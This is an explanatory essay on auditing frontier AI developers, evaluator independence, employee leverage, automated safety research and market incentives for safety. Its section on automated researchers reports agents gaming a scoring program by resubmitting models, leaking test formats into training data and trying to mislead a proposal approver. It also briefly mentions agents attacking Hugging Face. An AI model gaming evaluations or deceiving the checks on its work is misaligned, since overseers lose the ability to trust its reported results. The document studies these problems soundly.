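It is hard to tell from Enron whether choosing and paying auditors differently would have changed the result. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required factories with high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured what came out of the chimneys and drains and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose clients.

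The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory had no choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same pollutants again.
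- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements.

The researchers also sent independent staff to repeat the measurements at factories under the old system, so they could check auditors' reports in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

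The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report. Suppose 59 of 100 factories break the limit, and auditors correctly report seven of those 59. The other 93 factories get clean reports, but 52 of them (56%) are breaking the limit, so a clean report lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was complying. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory neither chose nor paid them. They evidently knew how to take an accurate reading, so more training would not have fixed the problem.

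The factories also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Those factories were most at risk from an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down or cut off its water and electricity, and tended to do so only in extreme cases. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment as its own policy.

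This is the strongest evidence available that changing auditors' incentives can change what they report and what companies do about it. But the new system changed four things together, so nobody can separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat checks or the higher, guaranteed fee. The risk from an AI model is also much harder to measure than pollution, and two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users.

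The results suggest that removing payment would solve only part of the problem for AI companies. METR already refuses payment for its assessments, but OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their evaluators. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators from a list of qualified groups. There are perhaps half a dozen such groups, so random assignment wouldn't change the choice very much. Repeat checks might help more. If a second group re-ran a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, careless or flattering work would be much riskier for the evaluator. Developers would also need a reason to act on the findings, and no US regulator can close an AI company's data centre over a bad audit, as Gujarat's regulator could close a factory.

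### A plan for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) outlines a full auditing system. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

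The proposal grades audits by how much trust in the company they require, on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current outside testing, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended now for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a review of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
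| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These grades would help readers who now see only that a model has had "independent testing". The August review of OpenAI, for example, went deeper than most outside tests, but it would be misleading to call it an audit of the company, because the reviewers relied on OpenAI to collect the data and were barred from assessing its safety practices.

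An auditor's access would depend on the level of the audit and could include a model's inner workings, training methods, records of who got how much computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor with the computing records could have settled the argument over whether OpenAI's Superalignment team received the 20% of computing power it was promised. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, because a model or its safeguards can change within days of a report.

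Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties to protect their independence, and that developers use standard terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body like the PCAOB to accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but don't require one before auditing starts. Some of them work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more business from a large auditing system. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm a little, though the proposed controls on auditors would bind those groups too.

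### Experts, secrets and access

Few people can do this work. Six METR employees are now examining a company with about 5,300 employees, and METR also has to supply people to OpenAI. METR says it recently raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which will help it hire, but developers can pay far more. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, so that one group can supply security specialists and another can test models. Some of the work, though, needs no rare expertise. An ordinary accountant could check whether a safety team received its computing budget, and a good investigator could find out whether managers had read a warning before a launch.

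Developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets or let hackers into their systems. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers had targeted it in May, possibly to gain access to frontier models, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators take away less information when they work on the company's premises and computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Anthropic also keeps that team's work from METR colleagues who deal with the company on other projects.

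Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. That is understandable, but a model's design can determine whether anyone can read its reasoning, which worried the researchers OpenAI fired. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture, after internal approval, when the risk assessment requires it. A better arrangement would let one or two evaluators see the design under a strict agreement not to work for a competitor for some time. They would publish only whether the design made the model harder to monitor.

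Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is harder to fix. METR has enough money to walk away from a bad agreement, but it would then have nothing to evaluate. Publishing the terms of each agreement helps, because a company that shuts out a critical evaluator then has to explain why. If AI companies inspected each other, as US nuclear operators do, that wouldn't remove the problem, because rivals have their own reasons to find fault or go easy on each other. A legal right of access would largely solve it, as long as someone other than the developer picked the evaluator.

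People also move between developers and evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, whose founder, Beth Barnes, also used to work at OpenAI. Evaluators who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems, but those who hope for a job at one may soften a report. In a worse case from financial auditing, the accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, used leaked information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 agreed to pay a $50 million penalty.

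Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and their outside evaluators, in either direction. A ban of several years would shrink an already tiny pool of experts and might discourage people from becoming evaluators. One year, the period used for financial auditors, seems a reasonable start, with a longer ban on evaluating one's former team.

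## Where comparisons with other professions break down

Accounting's one-year cooling-off period would probably suit AI evaluators. Other lessons from older professions are harder to apply, because safety researchers at AI companies work on a different kind of product and have different powers over their employer. Some of these differences make careful work easier for them than it was for a journalist in the 1990s or an engineer at Boeing.

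### Safety that sells

AI safety research often improves the model, whereas testing a drug doesn't make the drug better. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. The technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to millions of people. AI companies therefore have an advantage over drug companies, which run many of their trials because regulators require them: they have their own reasons to pay for a good deal of safety work.

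It also makes the researchers' independence hard to judge. Suppose a team spends a year reducing how often a model invents facts. The researchers believe in the project, customers want it and managers fund it generously. The Good Work researchers would call these converging goals. But an outsider would see the same thing if the team had gradually learned that its proposals succeed when they help the product. After a few years, the researchers might sincerely believe that accuracy had been the most important problem all along.

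Studies that could hurt sales, such as Anthropic's research on conversations that distorted users' beliefs, are a better sign of independence.

### No agreed measure of success

Heart trials that disagree about a drug still count deaths in the same way, and aviation authorities everywhere count crashes. AI safety researchers mostly rely on indirect measures, such as how often a model gives a dangerous answer to a fixed list of questions. A company can pick the measure that makes its model look good, much as drug sponsors picked flattering outcomes, and critics have no shared measure like the death rate to check it against.

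For the worst harms, waiting won't show us whether a safeguard works either. Suppose a new safeguard halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% (0.99¹⁰) to about 95% (0.995¹⁰), so ten quiet years would be very weak evidence that the safeguard worked. Nuclear engineers can't wait for meltdowns either, but they can at least test a reactor's parts separately.

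Nobody can measure whether a developer's safety team has made a catastrophe less likely. This mostly favours the companies, and it also hampers their critics.

### Harm to strangers

Most people harmed by a drug took it, and most people killed in air crashes had bought a ticket. They had some chance to choose another product, and sellers lose business when customers switch. AI systems can also harm people who have never used them, as Hugging Face found.

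In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from those that harm other people. Buyers can leave or demand a lower price, which gives a company a reason to be careful even where the law is weak. People who aren't customers can't put that pressure on the company. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, recommends more insurance, but the distinction doesn't depend on that recommendation.

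Nuclear power is the closest precedent, since a reactor accident can harm neighbors who don't buy the plant's electricity. Congress dealt with this partly by making every operator contribute to the cost of a large accident. AI developers face ordinary lawsuits but have no comparable scheme, which weakens the case for relying on their own interest in safety.

### No licence to lose

In the US, a licensed engineer generally has to seal the plans for a large public building. If she refuses because the design is unsafe, the developer needs another licensed engineer, who would risk his own licence by sealing the plans. A safety researcher who won't approve a system card because it leaves out a failed test has much less power. Her manager can ask a colleague to approve it instead, and no outside body will discipline the colleague for doing so.

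Journalists don't have licences either, but they share simple rules, such as the wall between the newsroom and the advertising department. AI safety researchers have few such rules. A licensing board would first have to decide what competent work is, and it might spend years certifying people in methods that no longer worked. A professional association could start with something smaller, such as a rule that members never sign a report that conceals a failed test.

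### Scarce staff who own shares

AI researchers have more leverage than most reporters had, because rival companies are eager to hire them. Tech workers have used such leverage before. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on software to analyse military drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

Staff have also tried to influence how the military may use AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand people asked Google and OpenAI to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen their restrictions. Anthropic had already refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, so these employees were asking their own employers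 to give up business.

But the most dramatic use of staff power at an AI company was to oppose its board. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. They may have thought the board was wrong, and it had explained its decision badly. But the firing also put at risk a share sale that would let them cash in some of their equity.

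Equity gives a researcher a personal stake in a launch. At the end of the first day's trading, 20,000 Anthropic shares were worth about $1.9 million. A researcher who held that many would lose about $190,000 if her warning delayed a model and the price fell by 10%. Shares can also encourage caution, since an accident that ruined the company would ruin her savings too. But the share price reflects only the harm that investors expect the company to pay for, so equity gives her little financial reason to worry about other harm to the public.

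### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of several frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They feared that companies might soon automate AI research and that people could lose control as a result. They also said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of such research.

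More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when Gold (2026) reported on it in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. By 2 August, 1,324 had signed, according to Willison (2026). They were still a minority, since Anthropic alone had about four times as many employees.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic founders among the letter's signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. When a chief executive signs too, a letter isn't evidence that staff can make their employer do something it dislikes.

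The signatories also wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Both could sign because the request was only to prepare for a possible slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The number of signatures shows how many people want the option of slowing down, but many fewer might vote to use it.

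Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, explained why they turned to the government. In a comment quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, he wrote that individual companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down" even if humanity would be better off otherwise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do.

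The signatories' shares fit this pattern. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its staff would lose money while OpenAI's gained. A limit on every developer would cost each group less and might protect the leading companies from newcomers. But it could lower the value of all their shares, so the signatories were asking for something that might cost them money. A promise to stop work under stated conditions would still have put more pressure on their employers than this request did.

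One signatory, John Schulman, hoped that companies would start designing the tools themselves. US competition law makes that awkward, because an agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel restricting supply. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter cooperation, and proposes explicit legal protection for joint safety work. Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on this in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but exchanging test results is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to release a product.

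### Models that do safety research

AI can now do some of the researchers' own work. In April 2026, nine Claude agents beat two people on one safety problem. That August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader experiment. The experiment came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result.

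The agents tried to fix ten known faults in small, openly available models, including flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.

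A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the model had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that greatly improved two test results but left a third unchanged therefore scored zero overall. The program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

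For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen partly for their results on that test also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost all of the faults in simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also paid experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, and then carried out the proposals themselves.

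| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 28 researchers, with 2.5 years' experience on average | Five agents per fault |
| Time | Up to eight hours each | Up to 48 hours |
| Attempts | 30 ideas in all, with no chance to revise them | About 150 scored methods per fault |
| Cost | $150 an hour | About $4 an hour per agent, plus chips |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. At these rates, running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips, which is less than the $1,200 one person could earn in eight hours.

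Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, since the people never saw how their ideas performed. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would typically be about eight points too high. The experiment shows that agents can cheaply search through many methods, but not that they have better ideas than a person who can also learn from failures.

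A monitoring program and a follow-up review found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a test into the training data or tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating they caught, and they warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

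In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65% on simulated tests of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it covers only those ten faults. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long training on other tasks. The version on the company's alignment blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits "well-characterized".

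Agents can work only on faults that somebody has learned to measure. Whoever writes the tests therefore chooses the research question, and at a company that may be management. Faults that no test covers could get even less attention as work on the others becomes easier. Chen and colleagues also say that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

An AI agent doesn't own company shares or depend on a salary, so in some ways it is freer than an employee. But it won't resign or talk to a reporter, and if agents can replace scarce researchers, the remaining researchers will have less leverage over their employer. Cheap research could also help outsiders. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, and a university could use it to study open models for a few thousand dollars. It would still need a company's permission to study an unreleased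 model.

### When profit pays for safety

A company that cares only about profit will buy a safety measure if it saves the company more than it costs. Suppose a measure costs 40 and averts harm of 100, but only 30 of that harm would fall on the company, through lost customers and lawsuits. Society would gain 60 from the measure, but the company would skip it because it would be spending 40 to save 30. If a new liability law raised the company's share of the harm to 50, the company would buy the measure, even if its managers were no more public-spirited than before.

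Liability may fail to deter harm that is rare and enormous. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 10,000, which is an expected harm of 100, and would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than 3,000. Even if the law made it responsible for all the harm, its expected loss would be only 1% of 3,000, or 30, so it would still skip a safety measure that cost more than that. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

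Compulsory insurance could help. With 5,000 of cover, the expected payout would be 50, and an insurer that could verify the measure could cut the premium by 50. Trout proposes similar insurance for frontier developers, ideally from a single insurer owned by its members, as nuclear operators have. Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for the damage, so the insurer has to inspect its customers properly.

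Companies may also underspend on research because its benefits spread to competitors. If OpenAI pays for a better way to detect deception and publishes it, Anthropic can use it for free. Publishing is good for safety, but it reduces OpenAI's commercial reason to do the research.

### Tsoy's model of the AI market

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models how much safety a market would pay for. In the model, one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation, but the provider suffers no direct loss.

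The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee, decides how much extra training to do itself, and chooses how much to sell. The cost of serving one customer is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* is the firm's own. The number *b* is the cost of accidents that training can reduce, and *a* covers all other costs. A higher β means that accidents fall faster as training increases. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, allows for the fact that the provider's general training is less useful to a travel agency than training on its own bookings.

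A firm adds training until one more unit costs as much as it saves. If a unit costs λ, and *A* is the profit a firm loses when its cost per customer rises by one, the firm wants a total of

(β*Ab*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, λ = 1 and *Ab* = 10,000, for example, that total is 100. The firm adds 40 if the provider's training is worth 60, but only 20 if it is worth 80. More work by the provider therefore replaces the firm's work without making the chatbot safer, until the provider's training alone is worth more than 100.

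Competition makes the firms do more for safety than would maximize their joint profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to spend. With five firms selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each values a cut in its costs about 2.3 times as highly as the industry as a whole would. If β = 1 and the provider does little, the firms then choose about 50% more safety than they would if they decided together. More competition isn't always better, though, because it also reduces the profits that pay for training.

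The provider is more likely to do too little training than too much. Suppose extra training costs it 60 and is worth 100 to its customers. If it can bargain for only 40% of that value in fees, it loses 20 by doing the training. The customers would be willing to pay the 60 between them, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided whether to do the training.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard, for either the provider or the firms, never reduces total safety in this model. If the standard is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges the firms for the risk. The invented example worked differently because the new law made the company pay for harm that had fallen on strangers. In Tsoy's model, new liability of that kind increases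 safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it may mainly reduce profits and leave less to spend on training.

These results support the view that business customers will pay for some safety. But they depend on accidents costing the customer something, and the shops in Petrova and Burden's scenarios stood to gain by misleading shoppers. Tsoy also assumes that firms are identical, that regulators enforce rules perfectly and that safety training never makes an AI model less useful. He has not tested his economic model against real spending.

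The model also leaves out catastrophes and any race to release the next system. Extending it to several providers leaves safety spending about the same only if customers find it hard to switch. Tsoy's results therefore can't show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic shortens their tests.

### Should a safety researcher take the job?

The best argument for working inside a frontier developer is that somebody there has to notice when a model is dangerous. Employees can examine a model months before release and change how the company trains it. Staff at OpenAI noticed failures that the tests had missed, and its researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the company shelved it. Engineers may also take a danger more seriously when a colleague raises it. If everyone who worried about AI refused these jobs, the companies would still have safety teams, staffed by less worried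 people.

People who refuse to work at these companies can accept much of this. They argue that a frontier developer's main product is ever more capable AI, and that most safety work helps the company sell it. A safeguard that makes customers comfortable with one model helps pay for the next, more dangerous one. A researcher who joins to restrain the company may slowly adopt her colleagues' views, particularly once she owns shares. She may plan to speak out in an emergency, but danger can grow without any obvious moment to do so, and she can probably speak out only once. She also cannot excuse herself by saying that someone else would take the job, because the company presumably chose her for being better at it.

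Testing whether models deceive their users is easier to defend than selling subscriptions, even at the same company. But the line between safety work and commercial work isn't always clear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, was developed partly as safety research and also made models more useful as products.

A third group wants to make safety a business. Cybersecurity became a large industry after break-ins grew expensive, and companies could similarly sell AI testing, monitoring and insurance. They could support themselves through sales, whereas nonprofits often depend on a few donors, and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 wiped out a major donor almost overnight. Customers also find out quickly whether a product works. But customers mostly pay to protect themselves, so preventing harm to strangers would remain underfunded. A testing company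 that depends on a few developers for its income would also have the same reasons to be lenient that Arthur Andersen had.

### Where they disagree about the facts

These groups share many values, and much of their disagreement is about facts. The most important factual question is how much safety work speeds up AI development compared with how much danger it removes. Nobody has measured either effect, and the balance surely differs between projects. A way of detecting deception might add little to a model's abilities, while a method that lets agents work unsupervised for a week could add a lot.

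They also disagree about how hard alignment is. Patient work inside companies could fix the serious faults one by one if they appear early, in models that people can still study safely. The August experiment is mildly encouraging on this point. But if the worst faults appear only in systems too capable to control, success with today's models could give false confidence, and refusing to help build the next ones makes more sense.

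The case for working inside a company weakens if outsiders can see nearly as much as employees do, as METR's team now can at Anthropic. It would weaken further if those outsiders could delay a launch, which they can't. The case also depends on how often employees can delay one. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 shows that they sometimes can, but it came after months of embarrassing incidents.

The business plan depends most on whether anyone will pay to protect strangers. Trout, who works in AI insurance, doubts that the right kind of catastrophe cover will appear unless governments require it. If frontier developers began buying it voluntarily, at prices that rose when they took more risks, that would be good evidence against his view.
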